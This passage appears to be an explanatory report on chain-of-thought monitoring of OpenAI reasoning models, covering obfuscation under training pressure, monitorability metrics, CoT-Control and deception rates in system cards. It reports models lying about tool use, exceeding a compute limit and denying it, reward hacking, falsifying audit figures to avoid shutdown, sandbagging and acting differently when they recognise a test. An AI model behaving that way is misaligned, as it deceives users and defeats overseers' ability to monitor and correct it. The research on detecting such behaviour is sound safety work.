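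The follow-up's finding challenges the alternative OpenAI proposed in its advice, which was to train only against monitors that cannot see the chain. The researchers developed a countermeasure for each mechanism. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a summary of the work, reports that these improved monitorability in two of three settings with no loss of task performance. The experiments were small and don't show how strong the effect is in training at OpenAI's scale. They do show that hiding the chain from the grader, as deliberative alignment does, doesn't guarantee that training leaves the chain unaffected.

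There is less evidence on supervised training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. If an earlier model's chains had become unreliable, its successors could learn the problem by imitation, and OpenAI would have trouble tracing it. One reader commented that the practice might do harm even when the earlier model's chains were fine, because it could teach the new model that chains ought to look nice. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice, and neither the review nor the comment includes a measurement.

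Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, thinks it is plausible that inherited chains and spillover from graded answers do more damage than the small amount of grading of chains that OpenAI did by accident. It therefore thinks companies or activists would be making a mistake if they focused too much on preventing direct training on chains.

### When a reward on the chain does damage

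Some later experiments did not reproduce the result of Baker and colleagues, and the chains stayed readable even though the reward should have encouraged the model to hide things. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation that extends the logic of the toy example. They asked whether a chain that scores well can also truthfully describe the reasoning the model needs for a high-scoring answer.

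A reward on the chain of thought conflicts with the reward on the answer when the reasoning needed for the highest-scoring answer can't appear in the highest-scoring chain. In the coding experiment, the model needed a hack to get the highest score on its answer, but mentioning the hack lowered the score of its chain. Other rewards on the chain are harmless. A model rewarded for writing its chain in capital letters can still write that it is about to hack the tests. A reward can even help if a good chain leads to a better answer, as when a grader penalises faulty steps in a proof.

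The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, the model had to insert a hidden weakness into a program, and in the other it had to track a series of coin flips. They sorted pairs of rewards into the three groups before training. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn, so some earlier experiments may have found no obfuscation because training stopped too soon.

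In the coin-flip task, a penalty on long chains led the model to abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it was keeping track of, although the task involved nothing that needed hiding. OpenAI has good reason to want short chains because users wait for every token and pay for it. It trained the gpt-oss models to reason at a low, medium or high level of effort, with longer chains at the higher levels, but it doesn't disclose in the card whether this involved rewarding shorter chains. A length penalty would be direct supervision as Korbak and colleagues describe it, but it might be allowed under a policy that only rules out grading what a chain says.

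The explanation supports OpenAI's rule for the case that prompted it, but suggests that a complete ban is broader than necessary. It is harder to apply in practice, because a developer can't tell whether two rewards conflict without knowing which reasoning the model needs to score well. A developer who believed the tests were sound would expect a penalty on talk of hacking to be harmless, since the best answers would be honest ones, but the penalty becomes dangerous when the tests contain a flaw the developer has not found.

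### Flawed rewards and trained chains

A flawed reward can make chains less informative even when a developer follows the advice completely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models, including both gpt-oss models, without putting any reward on their chains. They used three tasks. In each, they trained one copy of the model on a correct reward and another on a reward that contradicted the instructions:

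- The instructions asked for an answer within a word limit, and the flawed reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward paid most for strongly preferring the response by Google's Gemini to the one by Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to solve a programming problem, and the flawed reward paid only for code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

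Models with flawed rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models with correct rewards. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models wrote up to three times the limit after chains of thought that were mostly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt think this happens because a model reasons about what the prompt tells it to do, while training separately shapes what it does.

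Differences between the tasks probably explain why this result seems to contradict that of Baker and colleagues, who also started from a flawed reward but found very readable chains. Skipping tests in a large program takes some planning, and a model that can also earn its reward honestly has a choice to think about. Writing too much or always preferring Gemini takes hardly any reasoning, and Yan and Hewitt's flawed rewards rewarded little else, so the model could learn the behaviour without reasoning about it in the chain. Their monitor also didn't see the answers. In the word-limit task, a program that counted words would have caught every hack. On the programming task, where the hack needs more thought, the results for the gpt-oss models varied widely between training runs.

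Even so, the 95% recall in the coding experiment can't be taken as typical of models whose chains of thought weren't trained on directly. The company's recent models also suggest this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In a post quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed this to the model's greater intelligence rather than to direct pressure on its chain of thought.

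Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy. They collected attempts that had earned high and low rewards, had a language model describe what earned high rewards, and added that description to the prompt during further training. The models then began to mention the real reward in their chains. One wrote that it needed to "produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method places no reward on the chain, so OpenAI could use it without changing its policy.

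Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and train the chain itself. Their objective is to increase the mutual information between the chain and the output, which measures how much easier it is to predict the output for someone who has read the chain:

*I*(chain; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | chain)

*H*(output) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain, and *H*(output | chain) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model writes an innocent chain and then cheats, the chain barely helps a reader predict the cheating, so the score is low. The objective doesn't require anyone to label thoughts as good or bad. Anwar and colleagues applied it to three models whose chains had deliberately been made less informative, and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also improved models with undamaged chains, and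 monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour from those chains.

This method puts direct optimization pressure on the chain, which OpenAI's rule excludes, but it rewards chains that reveal what the model will do, whereas the penalty in the coding experiment rewarded chains that did not mention a hack. A possible weakness is that a chain written in a private code could also predict the output perfectly while being unreadable to humans. Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that this did not happen in their models. They propose the method as a separate stage after ordinary training, in addition to the current practice of protecting chains from direct pressure.

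## From o3 to GPT-5: monitoring real user traffic

OpenAI's next two cards for o-series models contain no results from a deception monitor. The company returned to the subject in the GPT-5 card in August 2025, this time using conversations representative of real use instead of synthetic prompts.

### The cards for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini

The o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025), published on January 31, includes no results from a CoT monitor and no tests by Apollo Research or METR. Its closest finding to deception comes from a set of programming tasks in which o3-mini sometimes satisfied the automated grader. OpenAI inspected the passing attempts by hand and found that the model had left major parts of each task undone without mentioning it. In several attempts at setting up a server for a model called Mistral 7B, o3-mini used an easier model instead. Its chains of thought might have shown whether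 it took these shortcuts knowingly, but OpenAI doesn't report what they contained.

For the o3 and o4-mini card, published that April, OpenAI left testing for deception and reward hacking to outside groups. Apollo Research gave a model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent training job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model said it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another reason for the job's success. In a different test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool if it was given administrator rights, then used the tool anyway.

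Apollo could catch these lies by comparing the model's statements with its actions. Sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, is harder to detect this way because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI cautioned that the outputs might not reveal it. OpenAI wrote that detecting sandbagging and reward hacking reliably would probably require analysis of the models' internal reasoning, which the card does not include.

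The o3 system card describes a "reasoning monitor", a safety model that could block responses about biological and chemical weapons. It was meant to stop dangerous information from reaching users. Unlike a CoT monitor, it did not check whether o3 was deceiving them. In a simulation on 309 conversations that testers had marked as unsafe, it missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

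In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't, or invented past experiences. The company suggested that reinforcement learning could teach models to trick fallible graders in this way.

To counter this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a missing network connection. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. It also removed important content from requests, for example by asking about an image that wasn't there.

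OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations. On impossible programming tasks, o3 gave deceptive responses 47% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 17%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. The difference was largest on questions about charts that had been removed, where the rates were 87% and 9%.

These three tests closely resemble the training, so they are weaker evidence about situations the training did not cover. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, uses questions that are unanswerable, ambiguous or based on false premises. Gpt-5-thinking declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3, a much smaller improvement than on the other three tests.

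### The monitor on user conversations

To measure how often the models deceived people in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a CoT monitor on a large set of conversations "representative of real production data". It used the same techniques as in the coding experiment. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%, based on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It did not disclose the size of either set, which model it used as the monitor, or how it obtained gpt-5-thinking's responses before release.

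OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, gives examples of what its monitors counted as deception:

- lying about which tools the model had run or what they had returned
- making up facts or citations
- expressing more confidence in the answer than in the reasoning
- reward hacking
- claiming to be working in the background when no work was happening

The kinds of deception flagged in the GPT-5 data varied considerably in seriousness, and OpenAI described some as relatively minor. It used a second classifier to sort the flagged responses by type. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was lower than for o3 in every category except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required it to. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

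OpenAI presents the monitor as a way to study its models and decide which problems to fix first. It does not report blocking flagged answers or warning the users who received them.

### From flags to an estimated rate of deception

The flag rate is not itself the rate of deception, but precision and recall make it possible to estimate the true rate:

true rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

Out of 10,000 responses from o3, the monitor would flag 480. Its precision is 81%, so about 389 of these flags are correct. Its recall is 84%, so those 389 imply about 463 deceptive responses in total, or 4.6%. The same calculation gives 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. These estimates are close to the flagged rates because precision and recall are almost equal, so false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

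By these estimates, deception fell by 56% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. But the comparison assumes precision and recall are the same for both models, and there are reasons to doubt this.

The monitor's precision normally drops when deception becomes rarer. In the o3 example, it raises about 91 false alarms on roughly 9,540 honest responses, a rate of just under 1%. If it has the same false alarm rate and 84% recall on gpt-5-thinking, its precision for that model is only about 55%. The model's true deception rate would then be about 1.4%, roughly 70% lower than o3's.

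A drop in the monitor's recall could have made gpt-5-thinking look more honest than it was. OpenAI rewarded the model for honest answers, and training on answers can also change what a model writes in its chain of thought. If gpt-5-thinking had become less likely to mention its deception there, the monitor would have missed more cases. Assuming precision stayed the same, recall would have had to fall from 84% to about 37% to explain the whole improvement. Such a large drop seems unlikely, especially as OpenAI later found gpt-5-thinking easier to monitor than o3 on average, but a smaller drop could still explain part of the improvement. If OpenAI published precision and recall separately for each model, readers could largely work out how much of the improvement was real.

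The rates can't be compared with those from the o1 monitor. The o3 rate is more than 25 times the 0.17% of responses flagged for o1, but o1 was answering synthetic prompts and had no internet access, so it had fewer opportunities to lie about tools. OpenAI also changed its definition of deception after measuring o1's rate, and it has not published results from running the newer monitor on o1.

### Deception in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

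OpenAI reported deception rates for two more models in December 2025. It measured the rates in user traffic by running chain-of-thought monitors on large samples from A/B tests, in which some users get a new model before its release. The table combines these results with those from the GPT-5 system card.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
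| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |

GPT-5.1's rate in user conversations was more than three times GPT-5's and well above o3's. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI doesn't explain the increase and uses GPT-5.1's rate only as a baseline for the newer model's improvement. It also doesn't give precision or recall for these measurements, so the small difference between 2.1% for GPT-5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 could reflect a change in the monitor or in the mix of conversations.

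GPT-5.2 did best with real users but worse than GPT-5.1 on two of the three staged tests. For missing images, OpenAI partly blames prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such an instruction can't say that the image is missing. But GPT-5.2 answered anyway 89% of the time when the requirements were strict and 54% when they were lenient, so strict requirements explain only part of the problem. On some programming tasks, the request did not match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, since the model was really attempting the task.

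Staged tests and traffic rates can move in opposite directions because a staged test measures how a model behaves in a particular difficult situation, while the traffic rate also depends on how often users put it in such situations. If users seldom forget to attach an image, for example, a model could become much worse at handling missing images with little effect on its overall traffic rate.

The series of overall rates ends with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) charts the deception results by category, and its text gives no total. OpenAI also changed its method. It took conversations between users and GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each. An automated grader then labelled the responses, which let OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour before any user had tried it. OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to look for large regressions,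 and concluded that a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour was unlikely.

The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared forecasts of this kind with what happened after release. It tracked 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, including deception and prohibited content. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

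Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and may have contributed to that model's high deception rate, though OpenAI does not connect the two in either card. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have exposed the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release.

The "production traffic" in their paper included only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 card whether it applied similar exclusions. If it did, the rates are weak evidence about long programming tasks, where METR had found o3 tampering with its scores.

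The same paper includes a small test of how much reading the chain of thought helps in ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, with and without letting the grader read the chains. For misaligned behaviour, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with the chains and 3.1 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading the chains helped much more in the coding experiment. But the WildChat test is crude, because old chats differ from current use in ways that cause errors whether or not the grader can read the chains, and an overall rate can be about right even if the grader picks out the wrong responses.

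### GPT-5's awareness of being tested

METR and Apollo Research both had access to some of gpt-5-thinking's raw chains of thought before its release. According to OpenAI, METR ran a monitor based on o4-mini on 789 attempts at its tasks and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR staff who read chains themselves saw that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of test. In one chain, it correctly named METR and the task, but in others it guessed the wrong organisation.

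METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, including one that no direct training pressure had encouraged gpt-5-thinking to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. An outside tester can't verify this from the chains alone, since a model trained to hide such reasoning might produce chains that look just as harmless.

Apollo Research tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or falsifying data. OpenAI reported rates of about 4% for gpt-5-thinking and 8% for o3 on scenarios designed to provoke this behaviour. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a later analysis by Apollo, gives 2.46% and 5.12%. These rates are lower because Apollo adopted a stricter definition of a covert action in one scenario, an impossible programming task, where the rate fell from 57% to 2.1%. Under the new definition, gpt-5-thinking still acted covertly about half as often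 as o3.

In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model must report measurements to an auditor, but accurate figures would lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of attempts when given a goal, and in 21% when also told that nothing else mattered. For o3, the rates were 0% and 1%, so GPT-5 was more deceptive in this scenario despite its lower average. With the stronger instructions, GPT-5 typically reasoned in its chain of thought that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. With the weaker ones, it sometimes invented an excuse. In one case, it made up a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

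Apollo Research also used o3 to search GPT-5's chains of thought for reasoning about being tested. In 48% of attempts, GPT-5 reasoned about how its behaviour would be graded or what the test would reward. In 14%, it identified the task as a test of its honesty or ethics.

The original card reported that GPT-5 showed such awareness less often in the attempts where it acted covertly, which suggested that it behaved better when it thought someone was testing it. Apollo later withdrew that interpretation. The correlation was very weak (*r* = −0.051) and came from differences between scenarios. GPT-5 recognised some scenarios as tests more often than others, and its rate of covert actions also varied between them. Within most scenarios, awareness and covert action were unrelated. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it recognised the test, apparently because it reasoned longer about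 the ethical conflict in those attempts.

Awareness of being tested could still affect behavior despite the lack of a correlation. A model might suspect a test and behave better as a result without mentioning the suspicion in its chain of thought. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research had already studied this question more directly with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises the results, which they published in September 2025. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers used covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task.

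They trained o3 and o4-mini by deliberative alignment, using a short set of principles that prohibited covert actions and told the models to report violations. Across 26 types of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The 13% for o3 is higher than either figure in Apollo's comparison with GPT-5, so the rates are comparable only within each study. On a separate OpenAI test with realistic ChatGPT conversations, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

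OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was so much smaller, but it suspects that the models' awareness of being tested played a part. The training made the models more likely to recognise tests, as did ordinary reinforcement learning for better performance. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the chains of thought. Removing reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it made them less common.

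This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect. It also shows that what these models wrote in their chains of thought could influence what they did next. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

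Monitoring real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote about being in an alignment test in 26.8% of attempts at scheming tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. However, ordinary conversations rarely give a model a strong reason to mislead anyone, which was also a drawback of the o1 monitor.

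The study's training makes the chains of thought harder to use as evidence. In a talk about the work, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the head of Apollo Research said that the reward depended only on outcomes, but that the earlier supervised training put some pressure on the chain of thought. After training, the models quoted the principles in their chains, but as with o1's mentions of policy, this is only weak evidence that the principles guided their decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

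Some of that reasoning was hard to read. The Decoder reported that words such as "illusions", "overshadow", "marinade" and "vantage" appeared in the chains far more often than in ordinary web text. A few unusual terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often referred to human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed connected with breaking rules. Others changed meaning between passages or appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

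A monitor could learn that "watchers" means overseers, but it would have trouble with a word that has no fixed meaning. The odd vocabulary may have developed because reinforcement learning doesn't grade the chain directly. The coverage doesn't measure how much the wording reduced a monitor's recall. The wording has not become steadily odder in later models, at least according to Apollo Research. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card reports that Apollo found fewer linguistic anomalies in that model's chains than in GPT-5.1's.

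## Measuring how well a chain of thought can be monitored

The fall in flags from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was hard to interpret because a low flag rate can mean either that a model behaves well or that its chains of thought reveal little. To tell which, a developer needs tests where it knows independently what the model did and can check how much of that a monitor finds in the chain.

OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* presents 13 evaluations of monitorability covering 24 environments, according to the company's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The score therefore depends on the monitor as well as on the model it monitors.

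Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought omits part of the computation, so it isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. A chain is inadequate for monitoring only if it lacks information the monitor needs or presents that information in a form the monitor can't understand.

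### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju ran such tests on multiple-choice questions in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They added hints to the prompts, including a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong option. The model answered each question several times with the hint and several times without it, so that they could measure how much the hint changed its choices.

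A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to find the steps of that solution in the chain of thought.

An outcome-property test uses behaviour that the researchers can check without reading the chain. For example, they give the model a programming task that it can't complete honestly and check whether it cheated. The monitor has to predict from the chain whether the model cheated.

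Many of the tests, which OpenAI calls neutral, don't involve misbehaviour. They include health questions and ordinary mathematics. The others cover sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), bias, and a broad group of problems such as lying and cheating.

### The g-mean² score

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. The true positive rate is another name for recall. The true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. For an outcome-property test, the score is their product:

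g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and leaves 80% of the honest attempts alone scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0, as does one that never flags anything. Flagging half the attempts at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest score possible from random guessing. Unlike the 92% accuracy that OpenAI reported for its o1 monitor, the score doesn't depend on what share of the test cases are bad. Process tests use only the true positive rate, because they include only problems the model solved.

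Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may choose the hinted option for its own reasons. Suppose it picks option B in 20 out of 100 attempts without the hint and in 80 out of 100 with it. At least 60 of those 80 answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which 60. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, its observed rate is 60%. OpenAI gives it the benefit of the doubt and assumes that all 48 flags fell on answers the hint had caused, for a rate of 48 out of 60, or 80%. In general:

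adjusted true positive rate = observed rate ÷ *R*, up to a maximum of 1, where *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of attempts that give the hinted answer with and without the hint, so *R* is 0.75 in the example. There are also two true negative rates, one for attempts in which the model saw the hint and chose another answer, and one for attempts without the hint. OpenAI multiplies the adjusted true positive rate by the geometric mean of these two rates. If both are 0.9, the score in the example is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

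*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the adjusted rate is an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects, and derived a corresponding lower bound. In the example, 20 of the 48 flags could have fallen on answers that the model would have given without the hint. The monitor would then have caught only 28 of the 60 hint-caused answers, or 47%. OpenAI's researchers derived equivalent bounds in a note published in October 2026.

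The gap is widest when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 40% to 50%, *R* is 0.2. A monitor that ignored the chain and flagged a fifth of all attempts at random would have an adjusted true positive rate of 1 and true negative rates of 0.8, giving it a score of 0.8 but a lower bound of 0. The choice of bound can also reverse a comparison. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model to be easier to monitor, and on one group of logic problems its score rose by 12 points using the upper bound but fell by 6 using the lower one.

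### The April 2026 release and the correction for noise

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the test datasets, along with code for computing g-mean², so that other developers could report comparable scores. They left out tests that rely on private or restricted data. They also corrected how they selected problems for the intervention tests.

OpenAI's model attempts each problem 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it. The original method kept every problem on which the target answer was more common with the change. But if a change has no effect, chance produces a difference in the expected direction about half the time. The method therefore kept many problems on which the change had no effect for the monitor to detect.

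Keeping only large differences would remove most of these problems, but it would favour differences that were large by chance, making the effects look larger than they were. The new method avoids this by using 18 of the 30 attempts in each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to compute the score, so lucky results among the 18 don't inflate it.

The correction overturned one apparent result. In the sandbagging test, which gives the model a reason to answer questions incorrectly on purpose, the monitorability score had seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run, as though the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes, which the old method had counted as sandbagging that the monitor missed. Under the new method, fewer than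 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

The selection still makes models harder to compare. A hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so their scores on the same test can be based on different problems.

### What makes a chain easier to monitor

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of models whose own values influence their answers, also reports much lower g-mean² scores for every model when the monitor saw only the response.

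More capable monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. When OpenAI tested monitors on o4-mini, longer reasoning helped more if the monitor could read o4-mini's chain of thought. This suggests that a developer can partly make up for a weaker monitor by letting it reason for longer, which matters for the hope that weaker models can oversee stronger ones.

Models also tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This is a practical concern because developers have reasons to train for short chains. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of training for shorter chains on three open-weight models. On a test of sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains up to 70% shorter.

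The results were worse on medical questions with a misleading suggestion, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but the three trained with the tightest length limit each lost more than 0.2, and one of them fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened chains left out the suggestion. In others, the model presented the conclusion as its own and mentioned that the suggestion agreed with it. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the chains relative to the original model's, not on their absolute length, so a long chain is not necessarily readable.

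OpenAI also studied how a model's size affects how easily it can be monitored. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a "monitorability tax", a term that Baker and colleagues had used for what is lost by not training on chains. The relationship is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

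Asking the model follow-up questions about its answer also helped. OpenAI kept the original chain in context and added questions such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model's new chain revealed more than its new answer did. These results are preliminary. A developer could limit the extra computation by using the method only on suspicious cases.

### Monitorability as a side effect of training

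In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Reinforcement learning could still make chains harder to monitor, since even a reward on the answer alone can affect the chain. OpenAI cautioned that two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training.

Xiong and colleagues studied the early rise by training two small open-weight models on tasks with answers that a program can check. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Monitorability often rose even though it was not rewarded, and the size of the rise depended on the training data. The table gives the average change in g-mean² across both models on questions about science, code and general knowledge.

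| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The link between a model's capability and its monitorability was weak and sometimes negative, so better performance did not explain the gains. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics, its average score was higher with easy problems (0.39) than with hard ones (0.21). They suspect that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to settle into consistent ways of reasoning.

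The researchers also found that the more monitorable versions paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less attention to the chain while answering. This is a reason for caution about the gains, because intervention tests work by putting something in the prompt, and a model that discusses its prompt more thoroughly could score well even if its chain has less influence on what it does. In a separate check, the researchers altered the end of the chain to see whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed with g-mean² on most tasks for one model but less consistently for the other.

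### CoT-Control

The monitorability tests measure what a monitor can learn from the chains a model normally writes, so they don't show whether the model could disguise its reasoning if it tried. In March 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks meant to measure this ability indirectly.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains that each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. The instruction might be to write only in lowercase, to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. The controllability score is the share of chains that comply, so a low score is better for monitoring.

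The current frontier models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI probably didn't count as a current model. The same models complied with instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. When they broke an instruction about their chain of thought, they often noted this in the chain. For example, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its chain that it had already used it, and then used it four more times.

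Controllability was higher in larger open-weight models, although the effect levelled off. It fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which reduced it by more than a factor of ten in one small model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve compliance, but the improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

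OpenAI called the low scores good news because a model that can't keep its chain of thought in lowercase may also be unable to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The company described the test as an early warning and said it doesn't know why the scores are low or whether they will stay low.

Part of the effect of length may come from the scoring. If a model follows an instruction in 98% of its sentences, a chain of 10 sentences has an 82% chance of complying throughout, but a chain of 200 has less than a 2% chance. Hiding a plan to cheat could require much less control, since the model might only need to leave out one or two sentences.

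### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to include a controllability score. OpenAI has reported both measures for its main models since then, usually with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for the monitorability tests. On controllability, each card uses a different chain length for its headline comparison:

| Card | Length of chain | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
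|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10,000 characters | 0.2% | 0.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 50,000 characters | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | about 5,000 tokens | – | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The figures are comparable only within a row. GPT-5.2 scored higher at 50,000 characters than at 10,000, although scores usually fall with length, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The rise to 1.3% is more convincing because it appeared on all five of CoT-Control's source benchmarks and for most types of instruction. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5 often discussed an instruction at length, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often followed it or failed to with little discussion. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model released with Sol, showed no such rise. OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the rise when it published the card.

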